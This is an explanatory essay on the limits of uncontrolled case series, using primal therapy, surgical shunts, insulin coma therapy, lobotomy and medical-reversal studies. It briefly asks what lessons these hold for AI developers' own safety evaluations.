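# Uncontrolled Case Series and Developer-Run AI Safety Evaluations: What the History of Unvalidated Therapies Predicts

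## What is an uncontrolled case series, and what does a controlled trial add?

An uncontrolled case series is a report on patients who all received the same treatment, with no comparison group that went untreated or received a different treatment. Doctors have long adopted treatments on this kind of evidence. Some of those treatments later failed in controlled trials, some held up, and some, such as the psychotherapy called primal therapy, never had a proper trial. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies now publish their own tests of the methods they use to make their systems safe, and these tests can be compared with the history of those treatments.

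Testing a treatment requires an estimate of what would have happened without it, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual directly, because the same patient cannot both take a drug and go without it. They estimate it from a control group, a set of comparable cases that do not get the treatment. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shares with regulators in Europe and Japan, states that a control group's one major purpose is to separate the outcomes that the treatment caused from those with other causes, such as the natural course of the disease or the expectations of patients and observers.

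A case series has no comparison group. Under many of the definitions discussed in *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews*, this is the only difference between a case series and a cohort study, which also follows patients over time but compares groups. Even when researchers measure each patient before and after treatment, a reader still has to compare the change with some idea of how the patient would have fared untreated, and the FDA warns that general impressions of this are often inaccurate. Patients improve for many reasons besides treatment, as Hartman (2009) explains in *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* A case series can still suggest what to test next, which is the use that *Different research designs and their characteristics in intensive care* assigns to it.

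### An invented example

Suppose that a clinic treats 100 patients for back pain and that 60 of them improve within three months. The clinic publishes a case series with an improvement rate of 60%. Suppose also that somebody followed 100 comparable patients who got no treatment, and that 55 of those improved. The estimated effect of the treatment is the difference:

60% − 55% = 5 percentage points

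On these figures the clinic has to treat 20 patients to get one extra recovery. Nothing in the case series is false, since 60 patients did improve. But the clinic would have published the same 60% if the treatment were very good and only 30 of the untreated patients had improved, or if it were harmful and 70 had. The clinic can't distinguish these possibilities because it never measured how many patients improve without treatment. Treating more patients would not have helped, because even with 10,000 the clinic could estimate the treated rate to within one percentage point and still know nothing about the untreated rate.

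A trial with 100 patients in each group has a different problem, sampling error, which is the gap that arises purely from the luck of who landed in which group. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far luck typically moves it, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07

or 7 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from roughly −9 to +19 points. The treatment might do some harm, or help nearly one patient in five, or do nothing. If it did nothing, about half of all trials this size would still show a gap of 5 points or more in one direction or the other.

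The researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 20 points, they would need fewer than 100 in each group. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current standard for reporting randomised trials, points out that detecting very small differences requires enormous samples.

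Small trials also mislead when they find a benefit. With 100 patients in each group, a difference must be at least about 14 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 5 points, any significant benefit the trial finds will be nearly three times the true effect or more. *Sample size*, an article on trial planning, gives the same warning. Dickersin and Chalmers (2014), in *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*, describe a 1978 review led by Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, which found that a high proportion of trials in major journals were too small to confirm or exclude clinically important effects. Thomas Chalmers, whose own advice was to "randomize the first patient", later thought the review had done more harm than good because some clinicians cited it as an excuse for running no trials.

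### Which error each safeguard removes

The cheapest control group is a historical control, a comparison group taken from records of earlier cases instead of from the same time and setting. It gives the clinic an untreated rate to subtract, which is better than having none, but the earlier patients may have been sicker, and ordinary care may have improved since. The FDA notes that untreated historical controls tend to do worse than apparently similar control patients in randomised trials, which makes the new treatment look better than it is.

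In *Comparison of anticipated and actual control group outcomes in randomised trials*, Moroz, Wilson and colleagues (2014) compared the control results that planners of randomised childhood cancer trials had expected, based on earlier data, with the results the control patients actually had. On average, the new treatments did 3.2 percentage points better than the actual controls, but would have appeared 7.0 points better than the expected ones. More than half of the apparent benefit would therefore have come from the choice of comparison.

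A historical control, or even common knowledge, is sometimes enough to show that a treatment works. The FDA gives the examples of general anaesthesia and cardioversion, which uses an electric shock to restore a normal heart rhythm. Both have dramatic, quick effects that are unlikely to happen without treatment, unlike the easing of back pain over three months.

A control group from the same time and place removes errors caused by changes over the years, but not selection bias. If the clinic's doctors offer the treatment to the patients who seem likeliest to do well, the treated group will do better even if the treatment has no effect. Randomisation, which means assigning cases to treatment or control by chance, removes this bias, even for differences between patients that nobody has thought to measure. It also justifies the arithmetic above, because probability theory then gives the size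 of the gap that chance alone would produce. Hopewell and colleagues add that whoever enrols a patient must not know which group comes next. A doctor who knows can steer patients, and trials that hid the sequence poorly have reported larger benefits than trials that hid it well.

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but people can still treat them differently afterwards. Patients who know they got the real drug may report feeling better because they expect to, and a doctor who knows may look harder for improvement. Blinding keeps patients, staff or judges from knowing who got the treatment, which removes the errors that expectation causes. It usually requires a placebo or sham treatment that patients cannot tell from the real one. Hartman notes that an untreated group accounts for illnesses that get better by themselves, but that only a sham group can account for the effects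 of hope and suggestion.

A controlled trial doesn't help if the researchers measure the wrong thing. A surrogate outcome is an easy-to-measure substitute for the result people care about. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) contrasts surrogates with how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Some surrogates are supported by evidence. Lower blood pressure does nothing for a patient in itself, but *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) cites trials in which lowering it reduced strokes and heart attacks.

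Other surrogates have failed badly. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats, which are associated with a higher risk of sudden death, and doctors gave drugs to suppress them. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial assigned 755 such patients to one of two of these drugs and 743 to placebo. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that the investigators stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months of follow-up, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo. A doctor without a control group would have seen the extra beats diminish and could easily have blamed the deaths on heart disease. Researchers can guard against this error by measuring the outcome that matters, or by using a surrogate only after trials have shown that changing it changes that outcome.

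The last safeguard, advance registration of outcomes, requires researchers to declare publicly, before the trial begins, which result will count. Researchers who measure twenty outcomes of a useless treatment should expect about one to look significant by luck, and without registration they can write their paper about that one.

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, all registered before publication, 2 did. Yet 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular outcome, which researchers might have presented as the main result if the trials had not been registered.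 The study itself compares newer trials with older ones, so something else that changed around 2000 may explain part of the drop. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether newer trials used tougher comparison treatments, and found that the share using a placebo had barely changed.

### The comparison with AI

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which the developer adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the program does well on a huge body of examples. Because nobody writes out the rules the program ends up following, the developer cannot predict from reading it how it will respond to a given request, and has to test it by giving it requests.

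A safety method is a change to a model or its surroundings meant to reduce harmful behaviour. For example, a developer might train the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or put a filter between the model and its users. In a developer-run evaluation, the company that made a model or safety method designs the test, runs it and reports the results, often in a system card. This document accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, the risks the company looked for and what it found.

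Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and reports that it refused 96 out of 100 in a test. As with the back-pain clinic, a reader would want to know how many the model would have refused without the training. The reader might also ask whether the company chose its measure before seeing any results, who judged the answers and what the judges knew, and whether refusals in a test mean less harm once the public has the model. Medicine developed a safeguard for each of these problems. AI developers may have equivalents, and they may not need all of them, since a company can do things with a model that no doctor can do with a patient. The history of untested therapies can help predict how AI safety methods will fare under stricter tests only if the two cases are similar enough.

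### Unvalidated and refuted

Any such prediction depends on distinguishing unvalidated treatments from refuted ones. A treatment is unvalidated if nobody has properly tested it, and refuted if it failed a proper test.

The back-pain treatment is unvalidated after the case series, and it is still unvalidated after the trial with 100 patients in each group. The researchers would have to report no significant benefit, but their trial had only about one chance in nine of detecting a true effect of 5 points. The FDA uses the term assay sensitivity for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. A trial without it will usually find no significant benefit whether or not the treatment works. If a trial with 3,000 patients in each group found a difference of half a point, with a confidence interval from −2 to +3, it would rule out the 5-point benefit, and most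 people would call the treatment refuted.

A refutation also covers only what the researchers tested. The heart-rhythm trial refuted the idea that two drugs prevent deaths in a particular group of heart attack survivors. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors then applied the result to patients with quite different heart conditions, for whom there were no direct data. The trial did not settle the question for those patients.

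An unvalidated therapy may work very well, and so may an AI safety method that has had only a weak test. Critics can treat a missing trial as though it were a failed one, while supporters can count the fact that nobody has disproved the therapy as evidence in its favour. Both are mistakes. How much to expect of the therapy or the safety method depends on how strong the uncontrolled evidence is, and on what happened when similar treatments were finally tested in controlled trials.

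## What evidence did primal therapy rest on?

Primal therapy is a psychotherapy in which patients try to relive painful experiences from early childhood and express the feelings they held back at the time, often by crying or screaming. It became famous in the early 1970s and a few clinicians still practise it, but nobody has tested it in a controlled trial. The evidence for it consists of its founder's accounts of his patients, some bodily measurements, and two small outcome studies that had no untreated comparison group.

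### From one session to a general cure

Arthur Janov, a Los Angeles psychologist, traced the therapy to a session in 1967 with a patient he called Danny Wilson. A theatre performer's repeated shouts of "Mama!" had disturbed Wilson, and Janov pressed him to shout the word too. Wilson did, and spent half an hour on the floor in distress. Janov taped the session and listened to it repeatedly. He later asked another patient to shout the same word, saw a similar release of emotion, and kept experimenting with his patients through 1968.

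Janov built a general theory on these sessions. According to this theory, children whose needs go unmet suffer more pain than they can bear, so they repress it, and the repressed pain stays in the brain and causes neurosis. (Psychiatrists then used "neurosis" for lasting anxiety and similar troubles that leave a person in touch with reality.) He believed that this pain was the only source of mental illness apart from genetic defects. He concluded that the only possible cure was to experience the pain again and this time express it.

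Even if the theory were true, the conclusion would not follow, because reliving the cause of an injury does not necessarily heal it. Reliving a fall, for example, does not mend a broken leg. David Freundlich, a psychiatrist who admired much of Janov's work, called the claim of a single cure premature. His *A Historical Perspective of Primal Therapy* points out that psychoanalysis and behaviour therapy had also helped many people.

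Janov published *The Primal Scream* in 1970, with the words "The Cure for Neurosis" on the cover. According to MacBride's *Does scream therapy work?*, the book sold over a million copies, and Janov claimed that primal therapy would cure 80% of all ailments. In Skeptical Inquirer (2001), Martin Gardner described a full-page 1972 advertisement for one of Janov's later books. It listed conditions that primal therapy alone could cure or relieve, including alcoholism, drug addiction, depression, psychosis and homosexuality, which American psychiatrists still classed as a disorder.

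Janov reportedly claimed a success rate of 98 to 100%. If nearly everyone with a long-standing neurosis had recovered within months, the effect might have been large enough to see without a control group, as with general anaesthesia. But a reader would first need to know how many patients had started treatment, how many had left, and who decided that the rest were cured. The psychologist Timothy Moore told Ornes, in *Whatever Happened To ... Primal Therapy?*, that Janov based his scientific claims on uncontrolled case histories and personal observation.

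The expected length of treatment also changed. In 1970 Janov wrote that patients were generally well by their eighth month, though some needed ten or eleven. In 1973 one of his therapists said that the need for therapy never really ends, and by then some patients had stayed for two years. A few years later Freundlich reported that most primal therapists, including Janov, expected treatment to take a year or more, with patients occasionally reliving painful feelings for the rest of their lives. In 1991 Janov wrote that treatment took a year to a year and a half, after which patients could continue mostly on their own.

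The therapists may have learned that the work took longer than they had hoped. But extending the timetable makes a success rate hard to check, because a patient who is still unwell after eight months can count as unfinished instead of as a failure, and a longer treatment gives people more time to get better for other reasons.

Janov and his first wife, Vivian, had opened the Primal Institute in Los Angeles in 1968. After the book came out, John Lennon, Yoko Ono and the actor James Earl Jones tried the therapy, and hundreds of other clinics began offering versions of it. *American Healing*, Edgar and Williams's history of such therapies in 1970s London, quotes a British journal that in 1977 called primal therapy "a growth industry". Janov had no part in most of this growth. He insisted that nobody could practise without his authorisation, and he registered the name as a service mark. Freundlich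 notes that most people in the field had nevertheless learned the method from Janov's books and from trying it on themselves.

This made the therapy harder to evaluate. Results from the Institute were little guide to what patients received elsewhere, and a trial of the therapy as Janov defined it would have needed his cooperation. Private patients could also buy it without asking for proof that it worked. Janov wanted Britain's National Health Service to offer primal therapy, but it never did. Edgar and Williams write that few of the new therapies got into the public system, partly because of cost and the need for proven efficacy.

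### The measurements at the Primal Institute

From the outset, Janov gave patients questionnaires and recorded their brain waves, pulse, body temperature and blood pressure. He believed neurosis was a physical fact in the brain, so recovery should show in the body as well. He and E. Michael Holden, his medical director, reported that a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure typically rose as the patient approached a painful memory, then fell below their starting levels. They interpreted the rise as a sign that the patient's defences were under strain, and the fall as a sign that some of the pain had been resolved.

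Janov also claimed that the therapy lowered some patients' blood pressure by as much as 30% and their temperature by as much as three degrees. These figures are the largest drops and don't show the average. Still, the readings may well have been accurate, and two scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, confirmed that patients' brain waves changed.

A fall in blood pressure after a session is a surrogate outcome. Trials have tied lower blood pressure to fewer strokes, but Janov had no such evidence tying it to relief from neurosis. A blood-pressure pill could produce the same fall without addressing childhood memories. Blood pressure also falls for a while after hard exercise, so two hours of screaming and thrashing could lower it through exertion alone.

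*Psychophysiological Changes in Feeling Therapy* (Woldenberg, Karle and colleagues, 1976) reports a better version of this measurement by a rival group. The study followed 19 new patients at the Center for Feeling Therapy, a clinic that former associates of Janov had set up. The researchers took each patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure immediately before and after 13 individual sessions. They did the same with 18 college students who went through 13 mock sessions imitating what patients do in therapy. All three measures fell significantly in the patients, and none changed significantly in the students.

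The mock sessions are some evidence against the idea that exertion alone explains the fall. But the students were not patients, and people were not randomly assigned to the two groups. The patients may have arrived tenser, with further to fall, or exerted themselves more than students who were only acting. Woldenberg and colleagues claimed only "at least a temporary reduction" in bodily tension. They did not measure whether anyone's life improved, and the therapy they studied had already moved away from Janov's.

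Janov's own work had little outside scrutiny. MacBride quotes a 1971 newspaper report that professional journals had repeatedly turned down his papers and that 15 psychologists walked out of a talk he gave. Two years later his Institute started its own *Journal of Primal Therapy*, with Janov as editor-in-chief. Rejection by journals left Janov's measurements without the independent criticism that might have pushed him towards a proper trial, though it doesn't show that a therapy fails.

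### Two outcome studies

Tomas Videgård, a Swedish researcher, followed 32 patients who entered the Primal Institute in 1975 and 1976. He interviewed them before therapy and again long afterwards, and published the results in 1983 as a doctoral thesis, *The Success and Failure of Primal Therapy*. He rated 4 outcomes as very good, 9 as good, 8 as medium and 6 as bad, including one suicide. He could not assess the other 5 patients, who left therapy early.

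If a success means a rating of good or very good, Videgård found 13. The success rate then depends on what one does with the missing patients:

13 / 32 ≈ 41% of everyone who started

13 / 27 ≈ 48% of those he followed up

The first figure counts all five missing patients as failures, while the second in effect assumes that they did about as well as the rest. If all five had done well, the rate would have been 18 out of 32, or 56%. Patients who leave a therapy early are often those it isn't helping, so the true rate is probably nearer the lower end of this range. Videgård put the rate at 40% and wrote that the outcome was about half as good as Janov claimed.

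Videgård's study is fairly strong evidence against Janov's 98% figure. That figure described only treated patients, so a researcher could check it without a control group, and even the most generous reading of Videgård's data falls far short of it. Janov could have objected that Videgård defined success more strictly, but he couldn't have blamed untrained imitators, because these patients attended Janov's own Institute.

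Videgård's results cannot establish whether the therapy did any good because, like the invented back-pain clinic, he had no improvement rate among untreated patients to subtract. He instead compared his results with those of two other institutions, and judged the Primal Institute marginally better than the Tavistock Clinic in London and markedly better than the Menninger Foundation in the United States. This is a weak historical control, since different judges had rated different patients, and people who travel to Los Angeles for primal therapy may not resemble people who seek conventional therapy.

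Videgård was also a patient of Janov's, and he conducted the interviews and made the ratings himself. In a scathing review titled *Ett hermeneutiskt haveri* (roughly, "a hermeneutic shipwreck"), Sjödén (1986) pointed out that Videgård had sat in the same group therapy sessions as some of the people he was studying. Videgård defended this by saying that he had made no systematic observations there. Sjödén found it strange that a researcher with a psychoanalytic outlook should think himself immune to unconscious influence.

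Sjödén also objected that Videgård wrote down his hypotheses about each patient after he had gathered the outcomes, though he was supposed to form them from the first interview and check them against the last. Another objection was that the main measure was Videgård's own judgement of each patient's prognosis, on a four-point scale, and that Videgård did not explain how he reached it. A "good" outcome therefore seems to have been partly a prediction of how the patient would do later.

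Videgård had also planned to compare his patients' results on a psychological test with those from an earlier Swedish project, until he discovered that the scorers had used different coding rules. Sjödén thought the comparison would have been useless anyway, because it could not have ruled out any other explanation for changes in the patients. He concluded that nothing in the study made it likely that the therapy had caused those changes.

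Sjödén was right about the cause, but he went too far in wanting to set the results aside altogether. Counting a suicide and five early departures takes little judgement. A patient of Janov's would probably lean towards generous ratings, so it is more significant that Videgård found only about half the success Janov had claimed.

In the other study, also published in 1983, Dahl and Waal assessed 13 patients before and after primal therapy, ten with neuroses and three with personality disorders. Eight had definitely improved on every outcome measure, which is a stricter standard than a single overall rating. One patient did badly, and MacBride reports that the treatment had triggered a psychosis. She also reports the improvement as eight out of 11 patients, which suggests that two of the 13 may have had no final assessment. The success rate is 62% with 13 patients and 73% with 11.

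Even the success rate among treated patients is very uncertain, because eight successes in 13 patients are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 32% to 86%. Dahl and Waal concluded that primal therapy deserved further study, which was a fair reading of their result.

The lack of a control group also makes the harms difficult to judge. Some people who seek intensive therapy are already in danger, and some would have killed themselves or become psychotic even without it. The two cases justify caution and would have justified a trial, but they cannot establish how often the therapy injured people.

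### The accusation that patients were faking

In 1971 a group of nine people left Janov to found the Center for Feeling Therapy. Two were certified primal therapists, and several others were still in training. Joseph Hart, one of the leaders, later said that 40% of Janov's patients had come with them, and that most of these patients had been faking their "primals", the episodes of reliving that were supposed to cure them.

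Hart's accusation, if true, is serious because Janov's theory depended on patients really reliving early pain, and his therapists judged progress largely by watching them do it. The accusation is also plausible, since patients had read the books and knew what their therapists hoped to see.

But Hart was running a competing clinic, so he stood to gain if Janov's method looked like a sham. The patients who followed him were presumably among the less satisfied, and they may have told their new therapists what those therapists wanted to hear. Hart's later record does not add to his credibility. The Center became abusive, and former patients accused its therapists of beatings, sexual mistreatment and control over the smallest details of their lives. It closed in 1980. Hart and his co-leader, Richard Corriere, lost their licences, and a lawsuit by former patients was settled for around $6 million.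 Both men co-wrote the favourable blood-pressure study, which measured nothing that could have revealed this kind of harm.

### What the defenders could say

Many patients said that primal therapy had helped them, and even hostile critics accepted this. In a 1972 review of one of Janov's books, quoted in the Press Herald, the British psychiatrist Anthony Storr called the claim of a single cure "not only arrogant but demonstrably false", though he granted that Janov had "made a lot of neurotics feel better". Storr put this down to suggestion. He thought that people who are told with complete certainty that screaming will cure them will scream and feel better for it. He had no controlled evidence for that explanation either, though a trial comparing primal therapy with an equally intense and confident treatment could have tested it.

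Freundlich offered a fuller defence. He thought that Janov's methods reached depths of feeling that other therapies could not, and he praised the training and research at the Institute. He also argued that professionals had rejected primal therapy partly for reasons unrelated to whether it worked. Janov had gone to the public before the journals, promised a quick cure, given too little credit to his predecessors and stated hypotheses as facts. Freundlich had a point, because a therapist can be arrogant and still have an effective therapy. A therapy can also help patients even if its theory is wrong. Critics such as Gardner denied that adults can recall their earliest years, but patients might still benefit from three weeks of close attention and permission to cry.

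The defenders had testimony, some physiological changes and two studies in which a fair number of patients improved. That is enough to justify testing a therapy, but far too little to support calling it "the cure for neurosis" or to justify the 1973 fee of $6,000 in advance for six months.

### What the courts and the experts concluded

In two cases about whether medical insurance should pay for primal therapy, German courts asked for an expert opinion on whether it was a recognised scientific treatment. *Primal therapy* (Ehebald and Werthmann, 1982) reports a literature search that found no ongoing reports of results, statistical studies or follow-up studies. It concludes that primal therapy was not a valid technique, and adds that most West German psychotherapists thought its theory questionable and its practice dangerous.

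Ehebald and Werthmann wrote a year before the two outcome studies appeared, but those studies would hardly have changed the answer. An insurer can reasonably refuse to pay for a treatment until somebody shows that it works, though a lack of evidence does not show that the treatment fails.

The same caution applies to a poll of experts published in 2006. The psychologist John Norcross and his colleagues asked 101 experts which of 59 psychological treatments and 30 assessment methods the profession regarded as discredited. They used the Delphi method. According to DePaul University's account of a later poll on treatments for children, experts using this method answer anonymously, see a summary of the whole panel's answers, and then answer again. The panel rated primal therapy as discredited. In a 1996 survey, 139 psychologists had also placed it among the treatments whose soundness they most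 doubted.

A Delphi poll measures what experts believe and how much they agree. The second round invites them to move towards the majority, which produces some of the agreement. Their opinion still deserves some weight, because they know how similar therapies have fared and can judge whether a theory fits what psychologists have learned about memory. But they had no controlled trial of primal therapy to draw on, so polling 1,000 experts instead of 101 would have measured professional opinion more precisely without adding any information about patients.

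Primal therapy is therefore unvalidated but, unlike the heart-rhythm drugs, it has not failed a trial. Many other therapies are in the same position. *Psychotherapy on Trial* (Scientific American Mind, 2006) points out that a therapy can be missing from the official list of supported treatments simply because nobody has tested it.

A trial would have required a modest number of patients for a therapy with a best-selling book and hundreds of clinics. If 48% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones did well, about 110 people in each group would have given researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Half a century later, nobody can say whether patients did better than they would have without the therapy.

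## How often did controlled trials overturn treatments adopted without them?

Primal therapy never went through a controlled trial, but many other treatments that doctors adopted on uncontrolled evidence did. How many failed depends on which treatments one counts. For six treatments studied both with and without randomisation, four in five randomised trials did not favour the treatment. Among trials of established practices published in leading journals, about one in four in general medicine and one in eight in cancer care showed that the practice was no better than what it had replaced or than doing less, a result known as a medical reversal.

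### The same treatment under weak and strong tests

The portacaval shunt is an operation for people with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that raises the pressure in the veins of the gullet and can make them burst. The surgeon lowers the pressure by joining the vein that feeds the liver to a larger vein that bypasses it. Grace, Muench and Chalmers (1966), in *The present status of shunts for portal hypertension in cirrhosis*, sorted 51 studies of the operation by how well controlled they were and how enthusiastic the investigators were afterwards.

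| Comparison used | Marked enthusiasm | Moderate enthusiasm | No enthusiasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control group | 24 | 7 | 1 |
| Control group, not randomised | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Randomised control group | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 32 teams without a control group, 24 were markedly enthusiastic and only one was not enthusiastic at all. None of the four teams that randomised was markedly enthusiastic. Four trials are very few, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If those teams had been as likely to be markedly enthusiastic as the other 47, the chance that none of them would be is below 1%. A better objection is that doctors who randomise may be more sceptical to begin with.

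The survival figures suggest that scepticism wasn't the main reason. According to the textbook *Statistics*, by Freedman, Pisani and Purves, about 60% of the patients who had the operation were alive three years later, in both the randomised and the non-randomised studies. Among the controls, 60% were alive in the randomised studies but only 45% in the others. The 15-point benefit in the non-randomised studies therefore came entirely from the lower survival of their controls. Those controls did worse because they tended to be in poorer health, according to course notes from UC Santa Cruz. Surgeons had presumably operated on the people who looked fit enough to survive a major operation.

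*A controlled study of therapeutic portacaval shunt in alcoholic cirrhosis* (1976), which covered 89 patients, confirmed the surgeons' observation that shunts reduced repeat bleeding. But patients with shunts also suffered more often from chronic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by toxins that the liver would normally remove, and they did not live longer, so bleeding was a poor surrogate for survival. In *Small-Diameter PTFE Portosystemic Shunts*, Robert Shields, a later president of the Royal College of Surgeons of Edinburgh, described a pattern that he thought the field kept repeating. A small, enthusiastic group would report encouraging results in highly selected patients, and pessimism would set in once other surgeons tried the treatment on more people.

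In 1982, Henry Sacks, Thomas Chalmers and Harry Smith extended the comparison to six therapies, including coronary bypass surgery, blood thinners after a heart attack, and stilbestrol, a synthetic hormone given to prevent miscarriage. They found that 44 of 56 trials with historical controls (79%) found the therapy better than the control, compared with 10 of 50 randomised trials (20%). Again, the treated patients fared about equally well under both designs, but the historical controls did worse than the randomised ones. Strayhorn (2021), in *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials*, notes that Sacks and his colleagues did not think statistical adjustment could remove this bias.

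On these figures, a reader in 1982 would have formed opposite opinions of the same six therapies depending on which kind of trial he read. That does not mean the therapies were useless in 80% of cases. Some of the 40 unfavourable randomised trials were probably too small to detect a real benefit, and bypass surgery does prolong the lives of some patients.

Randomisation has this effect only if it is done properly. *Bias in treatment assignment in controlled clinical trials* (Chalmers et al., 1983) sorted 145 papers on heart attack treatments by how patients were assigned to treatment. Death rates differed significantly between the groups in 8.8% of the randomised trials where doctors could not know which treatment the next patient would get. The figure was 24.4% for randomised trials where doctors might have known, and 58.1% for studies where researchers chose the controls without randomising.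 The most likely reason is that the groups were unequal to begin with. At least one characteristic that affects prognosis differed significantly between the groups in 14% of the randomised trials where doctors could not know the next treatment, and in 58.1% of the non-randomised studies.

The same pattern has appeared in cancer treatment. Moroz and colleagues describe a 1996 analysis of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, in cancer of the oesophagus. In studies with historical controls, the odds ratio was 0.32, so treatment seemed to cut the odds of a bad outcome by about two thirds. In randomised trials, it was 0.96, a 4% reduction that could easily be due to chance.

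One large comparison, however, found similar average gains under most study designs. Miller and Mosteller analysed 113 reports published in medical journals in 1980 and rated 87% of the new therapies as improvements on the old. The average gain was clearly higher only in non-randomised trials that assigned patients to treatments in sequence. But the therapies differed from one design to another. If doctors reserved randomised trials for the more promising drugs, those drugs' greater benefits could have hidden the bias in the other designs. Sacks and his colleagues avoided this problem by comparing designs for the same therapy, so their result deserves more weight, although it rests on only six therapies.

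### How often trials reverse established practice

None of these studies shows how established medicine as a whole fares when tested. Two teams with several members in common tried to find out by searching leading journals for reversals. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam et al., 2019) found 396 in general medical journals between 2003 and 2017. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* (Haslam, Gill et al., 2021) found 64 in cancer journals between 2009 and 2018. The reversal rate these counts imply depends on the denominator.

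| Reversals as a share of | General journals | Cancer journals |
|---|---|---|
| All original articles | 396 / 7,036 = 6% | 64 / 5,592 = 1% |
| All randomised trials | 396 / 3,017 = 13% | 64 / 1,542 = 4% |
| Randomised trials of established practices | 396 / 1,644 = 24% | 64 / 495 = 13% |
| The same, counting only reversals that a systematic review confirmed | 209 / 1,644 = 13% | 20 / 495 = 4% |

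Of the 1,542 cancer trials, 1,047 tested new practices, and a trial cannot reverse a practice that nobody has adopted. Haslam and colleagues are therefore wrong to take the 4% for all the trials as a sign that most cancer practices in use have evidence behind them. The relevant figures for how established practices do when researchers test them are 24% and 13%.

Even these figures mix clear failures with doubtful ones. Haslam and colleagues counted a trial as negative if its main result missed statistical significance, and by that standard a weak trial can "reverse" a practice that works. One of the general reversals is a trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties. Over about 11 years, the women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer (confidence interval 34% fewer to 4% more). That result leaves the benefit unproven but doesn't refute it. Another reversal, of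 a sleeping pill for older adults, comes from a trial with 16 people on the pill and 12 on placebo.

Other reversals are much firmer. Researchers in Ghana gave vitamin A or placebo to nearly 23,000 newborns to see whether the vitamin prevented infant deaths. The death rate was 24.5 per 1,000 with vitamin A and 21.8 with placebo. The confidence interval ran from 5% fewer deaths to 33% more, so any benefit would have to be very small.

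The bottom row of the table is stricter because it counts a reversal only if a systematic review, a study that gathers all the trials on a question, agrees with it. This row probably errs in the other direction, by undercounting reversals, because most of the cancer reversals had no such review and were therefore left out.

The rates also aren't specific to treatments that doctors adopted because of a case series. Olaratumab, a drug for sarcoma, a type of cancer, had a small randomised trial behind it when the FDA approved it in 2016, and thousands of patients received it. In 2019 a larger trial found no gain in survival, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug. If treatments with no controlled evidence fail more often than treatments like olaratumab, their reversal rate would be higher than the averages in the table, but we can't calculate how much higher from either team's totals.

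The cancer treatments had been in use for a median of at least nine years before the reversal, and one had been in use for 50. Doctors don't always abandon a treatment when trials find it ineffective. Chalmers (1981), in *The Clinical Trial*, reports that five trials with simultaneous controls found stilbestrol ineffective, yet doctors kept giving it to hundreds of thousands of pregnant women a year for a decade or more afterwards. They stopped only after other doctors described vaginal cancer in the daughters of treated women. Chalmers thought that doctors had believed the poorly controlled studies that favoured the drug and had assumed it could do no harm.

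### Insulin comas and lobotomy

Psychiatrists adopted two of the twentieth century's most drastic treatments on the evidence of case series. In 1933 Manfred Sakel, a psychiatrist in Vienna, announced that he could treat schizophrenia by injecting patients with enough insulin to put them into a coma, then reviving them with sugar. A course might involve dozens of comas over several weeks. Sakel reported that 88% of his early patients had improved, and hospitals in Europe and America set up insulin units.

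Harold Bourne, a young British psychiatrist, attacked the treatment in a 1953 Lancet article, *The Insulin Myth*. He argued that psychiatrists chose patients with a good outlook and then gave them far more attention than the hospital's other patients. Either could produce a high recovery rate even if the insulin did nothing. Senior psychiatrists replied that their own experience had convinced them, but that experience came from treated patients, which was the kind of evidence Bourne had questioned.

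In 1957, Brian Ackner, Arthur Harris and A. J. Oldham published a trial that randomly assigned patients with schizophrenia to insulin comas or to the same routine with barbiturates used to induce unconsciousness instead. Both groups had the same nursing, attention and impression of receiving a powerful treatment, and they did equally well. This refuted the claim that insulin was responsible for the improvement. The trial could not show whether the rest of the routine helped, because no group went without it.

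Hospitals reported death rates of roughly 1% to 5% from the insulin treatment, which also left some survivors with brain damage. If insulin added nothing to what a barbiturate could do, patients had run those risks needlessly. New antipsychotic drugs were already replacing the treatment by 1957, so the trial was only partly responsible for ending it.

Surgeons adopted lobotomy on even weaker evidence. In 1935 Egas Moniz, a Portuguese neurologist, had a surgeon cut or destroy connections in the frontal lobes of 20 psychiatric patients. He reported that seven were cured, seven were better and six had not changed, but he had followed many of them for only a few weeks. Surgeons later operated on about 40,000 people in the United States alone, and Moniz shared a Nobel Prize in 1949.

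Many agitated patients became calmer after a lobotomy, which exhausted families and staff in overcrowded hospitals could reasonably take for recovery. A British government survey of about 10,000 lobotomies performed between 1942 and 1954 rated 41% of patients as recovered or greatly improved and 28% as slightly improved. Another 25% had not changed, 2% were worse and 4% had died. The survey was a case series with no control group, so it could not show how many of the 41% would have recovered without the operation.

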